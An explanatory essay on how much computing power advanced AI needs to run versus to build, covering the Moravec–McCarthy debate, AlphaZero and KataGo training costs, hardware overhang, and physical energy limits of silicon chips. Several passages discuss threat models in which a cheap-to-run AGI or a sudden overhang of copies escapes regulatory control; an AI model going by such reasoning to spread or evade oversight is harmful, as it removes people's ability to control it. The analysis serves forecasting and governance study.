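# Hardware for advanced AI: the computing power needed to run a finished system and the computing power needed to build one

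## Running a finished AI and building one: the question and its terms

People have long asked how much computing power an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) program would need. "Advanced" here means able to do the intellectual work of a capable human in most fields, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many AI researchers have held that present or future computer chips are powerful enough to run such a program. Critics reply that this is weak evidence of when the program will exist, because building it takes far more computing than running it. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Hans Moravec were already arguing in 1976 over whether AI lacked hardware or knowledge. The question is hard to settle partly because "the compute required for AGI" can refer to several quantities.

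### What a trained model is

Most current AI programs are neural networks, which use a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a move. The numbers a network multiplies by are its parameters, and they hold whatever it has learned. A new network's parameters are random, so its output is useless. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a great many times. The result is a file of numbers, the trained model. Anyone with the file and a suitable chip can run it, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

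The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures a rate, the number of operations a machine does each second. "Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power in either sense. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) gives about 83 trillion FLOP/s for the Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics processor (GPU) from expensive gaming PCs of that year. Running at full speed for a month, one such card would do roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to store the parameters and fetch them from memory fast enough.

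Running compute, also called inference compute, is the computing power needed to operate a finished system. Final training compute is the computation used in the training run that produces the finished model. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use before that run to test ideas, most of which fail. Development compute covers everything used to build the system: experiments, failed and unreleased runs, the generation of training data, and the final run. AI companies' budgets can be divided the same way.

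Running compute is normally measured as a rate and training compute as a total, so comparing them requires choosing a period of use, which Byrnes sets at one year. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, Byrnes cites an estimate by the writer Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this from language models. The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap. Both ratios cover only the training of a single system, not the work of finding out how to train it.

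### Two claims

The running claim is that ultimate silicon can run a fully optimised system. "Ultimate silicon" means the best conventional chips that physics allows, rather than the best on sale today. A "fully optimised system" is one whose algorithms people have improved until little more running compute can be saved. The first working version could therefore be far less efficient without refuting the claim.

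Byrnes gives 75% odds that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do new science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that the AGI's method is widely known and that researchers have had about three years to improve it.

The building claim is that development compute is the binding constraint on how soon anyone builds the system. A binding constraint is the input whose increase would shorten the wait the most. Compute is the binding constraint if doubling the world's chips would bring the date forward more than doubling the number of researchers or the supply of data would.

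An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose the finished system runs on one chip, but nobody knows how to build it. The only way to test a design is to train it in full, which takes 10,000 chip-months (a chip-month is one chip working for one month). If researchers have to test 100,000 designs to find the one that works, the search takes one billion chip-months, or 1,000 months on a million chips.

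| Situation (invented) | Trial trainings | Time on a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Search as described | 100,000 | 1,000 months (83 years) |
| Chips ten times better | 100,000 | 100 months (8 years) |
| Researchers rule out 99% of designs in advance | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Recipe known | 1 | about 7 hours |

In the top row, the search takes 83 years, and throughout that time the world owns a million times the hardware needed to run one copy. Someone who points this out in the first year is right that there is enough hardware to run the system, but that doesn't tell them when the search will succeed. Once it does, the owner of the chips can train the system again in less than a working day and then run a million copies.

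So the running claim can be true whether or not the building claim is. In another case, the system still runs on one chip, but the tenth design is the right one, and each design takes a year of mathematics to think up. The ten trainings then need three days of machine time in total, spread over ten years. Extra chips would save at most those three days, whereas in the long search compute determines when the system is finished.

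Running an AI system and building one are linked both logically and practically. If no silicon hardware could ever run the system, there would be no point in asking what delays it on silicon. And because training consists largely of running the network over and over, a design that needs less computing power to run will often need less to train and test. This reduces the computing power needed for each trial but doesn't change the number of trials.

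The example is unrealistic in one respect, because its researchers pick designs blindly. Real researchers test ideas on small models, learn from failures and drop bad candidates early, as the third row of the table represents. How far thinking can replace trials depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is near zero, two inputs only work in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. When σ is high, one input can largely replace the other. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same performance with less computation, also reduces the 10,000 chip-months per trial. The building claim depends on how large the number of trials and the chip-months per trial remain in practice, and neither can be worked out from the computing power needed to run a finished system.

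### What happened in board games

Chess and Go offer a real case in which the cost of training, retraining and playing is on record. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. The program plays itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. After each game it adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

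l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) and π is the share of attention that the search gave to each move. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's instinctive choice of move towards what the search preferred after looking ahead, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next games.

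DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate those games. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes TPUs as a kind of GPU that Google developed for this sort of arithmetic. Another 64 TPUs of a newer generation updated the parameters. The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. The finished program played on a single machine with four TPUs, and at a minute per move it lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. If all TPUs are counted as alike, self-play alone took 45,000 chip-hours, enough to run the four-TPU machine continuously for about fifteen months.

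Those nine hours are final training compute. AlphaZero generalised an earlier Go program, and the work leading to it had taken longer. Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that DeepMind ultimately trained two predecessors, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, for 100 times as long. AlphaGo Master, which beat the top-ranked Go player Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, also ran on a machine with four TPUs, according to *Learning to Play*.

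Once DeepMind had published the recipe, the price of following it fell quickly. The cleanest comparison is between two Go programs trained on the same type of GPU. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of DeepMind's work, took 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, passed ELF's strength with a program called KataGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. That is a fiftieth of the compute, and since the chips were the same, the whole saving came from method. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns, for example, and hurried through the rest so as to finish more games. It also learned to predict who would own each point on the board, which told the network where it had misjudged a position and not merely that it had lost. (For DeepMind's own Go run Wu gives 41 TPU-years; the 34 hours reported in the 2017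 paper come to about half that.)

By 2026 a single person could do something similar in chess for $43.20 in hardware rent. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style network from random parameters in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. He says the sum covers "executing the recipe rather than discovering it" and leaves out his many development experiments. In those experiments, KataGo's mixture of deep and quick searches did not suit chess. A learned rule for deciding which positions deserved more search looked good when he checked it against deep searches, but in repeated live training it produced players 60 to 100 rating points weaker than the plain method did. An automatic test for when to switch to a bigger network once promoted one that was about 270 points worse than the network it replaced.

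His results also show that the compute needed to run a given model depends on how much it searches. Choosing moves without any search, the network rated 1,658 on his scale. With 100,000 searches per move, estimated to take under five seconds on one card, the same network reached 3,251. A smaller network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, still reached 2,873 with the same number of searches. It learned from games that a bigger network had already played, so the compute-heavy work of building the bigger one came first.

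Today's chess engines can run on modest hardware, but building them takes much more computing power. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine, describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Version 19 adds support for WebAssembly, which lets programs run inside a web browser. The developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from a separate project, Leela, and they still ask volunteers to donate processor time for development.

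Board games therefore support the critics' point that building a system takes far more computing power than running it. They are weaker evidence that compute was the binding constraint. DeepMind had thousands of chips and got there first, which fits that claim. But KataGo's fiftyfold saving in compute means that a team with better ideas could have matched ELF with far less hardware, though nobody knows how long those ideas would have taken to find without the big runs to learn from.

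### Smaller than an insect's brain

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a bolder conclusion about running a finished AI, in remarks that Byrnes reproduces. He said that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's, though people once thought chess drew on all of human intelligence. He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it is unclear how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow would beat people at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

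Byrnes roughly checked the insect part. He guessed that superhuman chess of AlphaZero's kind needs fewer than 50 million parameters, against perhaps a billion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in a honey bee. Braun's network is smaller still, with 6.3 million parameters. Parameter counts somewhat understate the arithmetic behind a move, because a network of this type reuses each parameter all over the board and runs afresh for every new position in the search. The comparison still seems fair as a point about size. The step from chess to science is a conjecture, and Christiano offered it as one. Even if it is right, it concerns only the computing power needed to run a finished system. Finding a crow-sized AI scientist could still take 100,000 training runs.

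### Why the answer matters

A forecaster who considers only running compute will compare the computing power of chips and brains, and expect advanced AI about when chips catch up. If the building claim is right, the date depends on the world's stock of chips and how much of it goes to experiments. The difference between these views matters more once AI systems do AI research themselves. In *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a talk from September 2023, Davidson suggested that progress in AI software might then speed up perhaps tenfold, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. Development compute could be another bottleneck, because even a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

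Byrnes accepts the claim about running a finished AI but doubts that the decisive research needs the largest machines. He argues that people do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the better algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a far more compute-efficient kind of AI to appear suddenly in a world unprepared for it.

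Running compute matters most for who could operate such a system. Regulators might keep track of an AI that needs thousands of high-end GPUs in one place, but they would have little hope of tracking one that fits in a gaming PC. By Byrnes's count, people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards at the time, apparently mostly for home use. He thinks that even if training took a huge amount of compute, this would not restore control for long, because the parameter file would leak sooner or later, and adapting a trained model to a new purpose takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

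## The early argument: is hardware or knowledge missing?

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Hans Moravec, then at Stanford's AI laboratory, compared vision programs with the human visual system and concluded that computers of the day were about a million times too slow. He called this gap "a major distorting influence" on AI research and a reason for its disappointing progress. He thought that advances in electronics could close it within ten years.

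He argued that slow machines distorted research by pushing people into the wrong kind of work. In his view, researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which try enormous numbers of possibilities, but no computer could run them in a reasonable time. So researchers looked for methods that needed less computation, even where nothing suggested that any existed. With more computing power, they could have compared the competing schemes "by experiment" and used the results to improve them. Faster machines would also do some of the work, for example by turning easily written programs into efficient ones.

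Moravec's analogy was flight. Birds proved that heavy things can fly, but early aircraft struggled because they lacked power, and he thought engineers could best refine the aerodynamics once they had some poor aeroplanes to learn from. He also gave a more formal reason to expect the first working AI to be wasteful. The number of possibilities a designer must check to find the best arrangement of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose there are 30 parts with two options each. Finding the best arrangement then means checking 2³⁰ possibilities, or about a billion. A designer who settles ten parts at a time checks only 3 × 2¹⁰, or about 3,000, plus a little overall planning. The result is probably bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, but it is finished much sooner. More computing power therefore shortens the design work, because designers can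 accept a wasteful result.

John McCarthy, who had named the field, answered within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, while Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the increase Moravec wanted.

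McCarthy could hold both views because he already distinguished running an AI from building one. His claim that a 1976 computer could do the job was about running a finished AI. It was a very strong claim, since his laboratory's PDP-10 carried out just under a million instructions a second, while the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate does over 80 million times as many operations. The shortest path to AI concerns building one, and he conceded that faster machines might help a great deal with that.

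He also drew a test from Moravec's own numbers, which implied that a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, almost two days, to process a single million-pixel picture as fully as human vision does. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model would need only about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, somebody should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision at these slow speeds.

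This is a good argument against the view that researchers already had the right program, but a weaker one against Moravec's point about experiments. At two days per picture, a researcher can process about 200 pictures in a year, which would take 20 seconds at the human rate of ten a second. So slow hardware might have been why nobody had found the right program.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

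Two decades later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI programs improve at about the pace at which AI researchers get faster machines. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed this to budgets. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As prices fell, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

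He wrote that in those eight years machines began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. He compared this with chess, where computer companies had lent programmers their best machines throughout the stall and programs had improved steadily from beginner to world champion. Some of the successes of the 1990s also relied on methods that made little sense on slower machines. For example, programs for reading print depended on hand-made detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

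This record doesn't isolate the effect of faster machines from everything else that changed in the 1990s. Chess also shows how far better methods can go on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke reports that a modern version of Stockfish running on a 1994 PC processor reaches the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A home computer could therefore have played at Deep Blue's level three years before that match if the program had existed. Programmers took many more years to write it, and they had much faster computers to test it on.

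The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computers determine the pace of AI research. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the largest machine had not become more powerful either. Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because processor speed seemed to be the obstacle there. They had chosen fields where they thought their programs lacked knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect faster chips to help with that.

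Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one. Special-purpose machines had disappointed him. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice what his desktop computer delivered. He thought that most human know-how is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both computing power and stored information. When Hanson pressed him, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got computers that could perform 100 trillion operations a second.

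He then expressed his intuition as a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation started at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS (a figure he got by scaling up from the retina), and that the price of computing halved every year.

| Researchers | Computing power per researcher | Hardware sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | year 20 |
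| 500 | 2 workstations | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | year 17 |
| 10 | a $10 million supercomputer | year 14 |

Concentrating the money on fewer researchers gains little time. When computing prices halve every year, giving each researcher k times as much computing brings the date forward by only log₂ k years, which is three years for a factor of 8 and under seven for a factor of 100. Moravec wrote that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", and he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by year 14.

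In this model the hardware is sufficient as soon as one researcher's computer can run the finished AI. Moravec left out development compute, the computing that the trial and error would take. Hanson asked how many trials the job takes, what each one costs, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. He would have preferred a production function, an economist's formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of machines and people, so that planners could find the best mix. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

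Moravec had only an upper limit for the number of trials. He estimated that evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and thought engineers had already repeated much of that work. This limit is too loose to be useful, since running 10¹⁸ trials at a million a second would take over 30,000 years.

Another contributor to the *Peer Commentary*, Wlodzislaw Duch, cited the Fifth Generation project as a case where speed hadn't helped. The project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Duch considered speed and the right program structure both necessary.

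### Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited singularity

In 2010 two researchers set out the hardware argument step by step, so that people could see which step was carrying the weight. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed versions of it to Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge:

1. Within several decades, computing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap.
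2. Once it is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a conference talk summary, allows 30 years for the software. It adds a step from human-level AI to an "intelligence explosion" by 2070, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. Sandberg found the hardware premise pretty plausible and the explosion moderately plausible. Critics usually attacked the software premise, because people can own a fast computer without knowing how to program it.

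That premise depends on how much hardware helps research. In many fields, Sandberg and Shulman found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI. Faster machines had brought striking gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also helped indirectly, by making larger datasets usable and drawing clever people into computer science. But improvements in software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

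Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks in research, steps that have to come one after another. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before starting the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. Its engineers have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds, and extra staff can't remove the wait unless a new tool, such as an accurate simulator, lets them test in parallel.

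The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Moravec, AI programs received almost none of that growth before 1990. Even if the computing power available to them had kept doubling every year from 1998 to 2010, it would have grown only about two-million-fold since 1970. The talk also predates the large neural networks of the later 2010s, such as AlphaZero. Waiting for an experiment often means waiting for a computation to finish, and in those cases faster chips shorten the serial steps too.

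Shulman and Sandberg concluded that a singularity should be gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies, and the supply of new chips will limit any intelligence explosion. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving while people search for the program. By the time they find it, there will be a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists. The owners can then start a great many copies at once.

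Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited world is short of running compute, but a world can also be short of development compute. In the invented search from the opening section, a million chips spend 83 years looking for a program that runs on one of them. Hardware determines when the search ends, but there is still an enormous overhang at that point, because the same chips can then run a million copies of the program. A sudden change could therefore follow whether the bottleneck was hardware or knowledge. It is also disputed whether the copies could then keep improving AI software without additional chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the shortage of compute as the best objection to the idea that they could.

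### Could a computer from the 1980s be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has made much stronger claims than McCarthy about how little computing power a finished system would need. In remarks that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reproduces, he said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thinking at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with worse motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. He guessed that coming fairly close to that would take them a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand.

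Byrnes knows of no written justification for these claims and has two objections to the 286. First, it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to do human-level work with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes work things out when needed instead of storing them, but the 286 is probably too slow for that. He takes his second objection, about vision, from an online comment. A modest 640 × 480 video at 30 frames a second contains about nine million pixels per second. A 286 runs at roughly ten million clock cycles a second, so it can't keep up with the video if each pixel needs even a few operations.

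The vision objection matters less if the AI only has to do mathematics or write programs. The memory objection is harder to avoid, and it partly applies to the 1995 machine too. Home computers that year seldom had more than 16 megabytes of working memory, although their disks held far more. Byrnes considers the question unimportant in practice, because an AI that fits on a 2023 gaming PC would already be nearly impossible to control.

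Yudkowsky gives a low estimate of running compute, but he doesn't use hardware to predict when AI will arrive. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contains an imaginary conversation in which Moravec starts from 10¹³ operations a second and predicts strong AI around 2010. The fictional Moravec is confident that even two tenfold errors would shift the date by only seven years. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 100 does take about seven years to make up. But that margin covers only mistakes about the hardware, not the possibility that the chips arrive before anyone knows what to run on them.

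Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and a 2023 gaming card reaches about 83 million if each FLOP counts as one instruction. But the accuracy of his hardware forecast doesn't show that anyone can write a program that makes such a PC as capable as a human.

### Ideas-limited and compute-limited research

McCarthy and Moravec differed partly over how researchers make progress. In a later online debate, AI researchers illustrated the difference with two imaginary colleagues. Alice thinks promising ideas are rare but usually work, while Bob thinks they are common but usually fail. Alice calls research "ideas-limited" because, with a textbook from the future, she could write the program and train it quickly. Bob calls it "compute-limited" because most of his work is ruling out bad ideas, which he can do faster with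 more computing power.

The textbook would help Bob just as much, since he would learn from it which of his many ideas works. If the textbook would be enough, the world already has the chips to run the program and to train it once. Alice and Bob disagree about how people can discover what is in the textbook without having it.

Alice can point out that researchers often ignore known ways of training networks faster, which is odd if they are desperate for computing power. Bob can reply that renting more chips may be cheaper than paying engineers to reduce the number needed. Alice can also argue from diminishing returns. If each step up in performance takes ten times as much computing as the last, a hundredfold increase in hardware gives only two more steps, and a method whose computing needs grow more slowly will soon overtake the old one. Better ideas can therefore be worth more than better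 chips, but somebody still has to find the better method, and Bob expects that to take many failed experiments.

### Does only the first system matter?

Byrnes's gaming-PC estimate is for an AGI that researchers have already had time to improve. He considers the objection that we should ask about the first AGI instead. According to this objection, the first AGI will presumably be so inefficient that it can barely run on the biggest cluster available, and efficient versions will arrive after AGI has already changed the world. Moravec's reasoning about design in stages supports the objection, since people who want a working system quickly will normally accept an inefficient one.

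Byrnes replies that the first AGI may not need one of the biggest clusters. A small team that found the better algorithm might well bring it to human level on the machines it had, rather than first adapting the program to run on thousands of chips and persuading investors to pay for them. AI Impacts says the first software to match a human in value for money might need hardware costing a thousand times as much as a person and do a thousand times the work, or it might work at human level on far less hardware. The history of Go programs fits the objection better than Byrnes's reply, because DeepMind's large runs came before KataGo's fiftyfold saving. But Go is only one case, and DeepMind already had a method that worked well at scale.

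People who raise the objection expect that by the time efficient AGI spreads, humanity will either be dead or have AGI helpers that try to do what their users intend and can give advice. Byrnes's other reply is that the prospect of such helpers is no reason to put off thinking about what happens once anyone can run an AGI at home.

That may be right, but it doesn't help predict the date, which depends on the first, clumsy version and the failed attempts before it. Byrnes notes that the objection barely weakens another use of his estimate, which is to answer people who think running a human-level AI on chips would take an impossible amount of computing power and electricity.

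## What physics allows silicon to do

The claim that a human-level AI would need an impossible amount of electricity is about physics, and simple arithmetic can do much to check it. A chip contains billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, connected by wires. It represents each bit (a 0 or a 1) by the presence or absence of a small electric charge. It changes bits by charging and draining transistors and wires, and in ordinary chips almost all the energy this uses turns into heat. Electricity and cooling are both limited, so it matters how many operations a chip performs per joule. (One watt is one joule per second.) A chip also has to move numbers between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, which often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic.

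### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always releases some heat. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, which gives

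Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies only to erasure. A reversible circuit, which keeps enough information to recover its inputs, could in principle use less energy. Such circuits are very hard to build with today's technology, and conventional chips erase bits constantly.

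Real chips stay far above the bound, partly because they have to be reliable. An energy barrier E keeps a stored bit in place, and random thermal motion carries the bit over it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per opportunity. If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit is useless. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which makes about 5 × 10²⁷ opportunities for error per year. Keeping errors to about one a year takes a barrier of 64 kT, or some 90 times the Landauer bound. This is a simplified sum, but it agrees with Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, who allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability. (They print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the bound itself, which is kT without the ln 2. At their level of precision the slip makes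 no difference.)

Wires use even more energy than switches. Charging and draining a wire turns CV² of energy into heat, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. Transistors have become much smaller, but a centimetre of wire has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007. Spacing the wires further apart would reduce the capacitance, but signals would then have further to travel. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100.

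Data travels farthest when it comes from main memory, which sits outside the processor. Ho and colleagues give energies of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip, and 5 for fetching one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation that uses it.

### How efficient conventional chips could become

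Ho and colleagues wanted to know how many operations per joule CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever reach. They add up the energy of the switches and the energy of the wires:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch charges one wire, and the wires have capacitance c per metre and average length L.

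| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimate uses 4-bit numbers because neural networks tolerate low precision and shorter numbers need smaller circuits. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs roughly 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at any one time, which gives the 30 in the table. The upper end of the range is based on the H100, an actual chip that has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, because it also needs circuits for control and other tasks. Applying that ratio to the 4-bit multiplier's 300 transistors gives 3,000.

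The voltage has a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, but at that level a transistor that is "off" passes a quarter as much current as one that is "on". Ho and colleagues consider this unworkable in a complex chip and set their minimum at 100 millivolts. They leave out leakage, the current that escapes through idle transistors. In a chip of the H100's size, leakage would have consumed 520 watts with older transistor designs, but consumes only about a hundredth of a watt with newer ones.

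They then drew random values from these ranges many thousands of times, spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. They divide this by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, because multiplication circuits grow with the square of the number of bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. If the results follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. GPUs have been doubling their efficiency roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take 21 years.

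One entry in the paper's summary table looks ten times too low. The paper's ranges imply an upper limit of 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule from wires alone, but the table gives a tenth of that. The average does not depend on this entry. Putting the middle of every range into the formula gives 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, within a factor of two of the published result. At those middle values, the switches and the wires use about the same energy.

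A more serious weakness is that the model includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching a 4-bit number from main memory takes 20 picojoules today. At the estimated limit, an operation would take 0.0002 picojoules, so a chip would have to use each fetched number over 90,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetching. Unless memory also improves, a real machine would fall far short of the limit on work that uses each number only a few times.

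### Watts for a fixed amount of work

A system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, could get this from one H100 drawing 700 watts. Nvidia's Rubin generation (2026–2027) does more operations per joule, mainly because it works with 4-bit numbers. A 2-gigawatt data centre with about 5,000 Rubin racks could do roughly 2.5 × 10²² of these 4-bit operations per second at full speed, or 1.3 × 10¹³ per joule.

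| Hardware | Number format | Power for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 700 W |
| Rubin data centre, everything included | 4-bit | about 80 W |
| Estimated limit | 16-bit | 3.4 W (0.7 to 17) |
| Estimated limit | 4-bit | 0.2 W (0.04 to 1) |
| Landauer bound, 30 erased bits per operation | 4-bit | under 0.0001 W |

Rubin still falls short of the 4-bit limit by a factor of about 370. It has more room to improve than the H100 because real chips gain less from using fewer bits per number than the square rule implies.

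These figures make it hard to object to the running claim on the grounds of electricity use. Even if a human-level system needed a thousand times as much computation, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it would draw 700 kilowatts on H100s and 3.4 kilowatts at the limit, about as much as a large electric oven. However, we can't work out how many operations a mind needs from the physics of how much energy each one takes.

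Electricity is also a minor expense so far. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. If chips become much cheaper, the cost of electricity will limit how far the price of computing can fall.

### Waiting for memory

By about 1995, processors commonly stood idle while they waited for data from main memory, according to Single Lunch's *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU* (2024). Engineers responded by adding caches, which are small memories on the processor that hold the data it is likely to need next, and circuits that fetch data before the program needs it. A cache can't just be enlarged to hold everything, because data in a larger cache is further from the arithmetic circuits and takes longer to reach them.

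To write each piece of a text, a chip running a language model has to read every parameter the model uses from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with each. An H100's memory delivers about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, and a 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes. For a single user, the chip can therefore do about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.3% of what its arithmetic circuits could handle. The usual remedy is to serve several hundred users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter several hundred times before fetching the next.

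Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of brains and chips, argues that a GPU matches the brain in nominal FLOP/s but has about a thousand times less memory and memory bandwidth. Running one brain-sized network would then take 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at little extra cost. Adding more GPUs would produce more copies, but each would still think at roughly human speed. If he is right, nobody can economically run just one copy on such hardware, and Byrnes's gaming-PC estimate is far too optimistic. His conclusion assumes that the system has to be as large as a brain.

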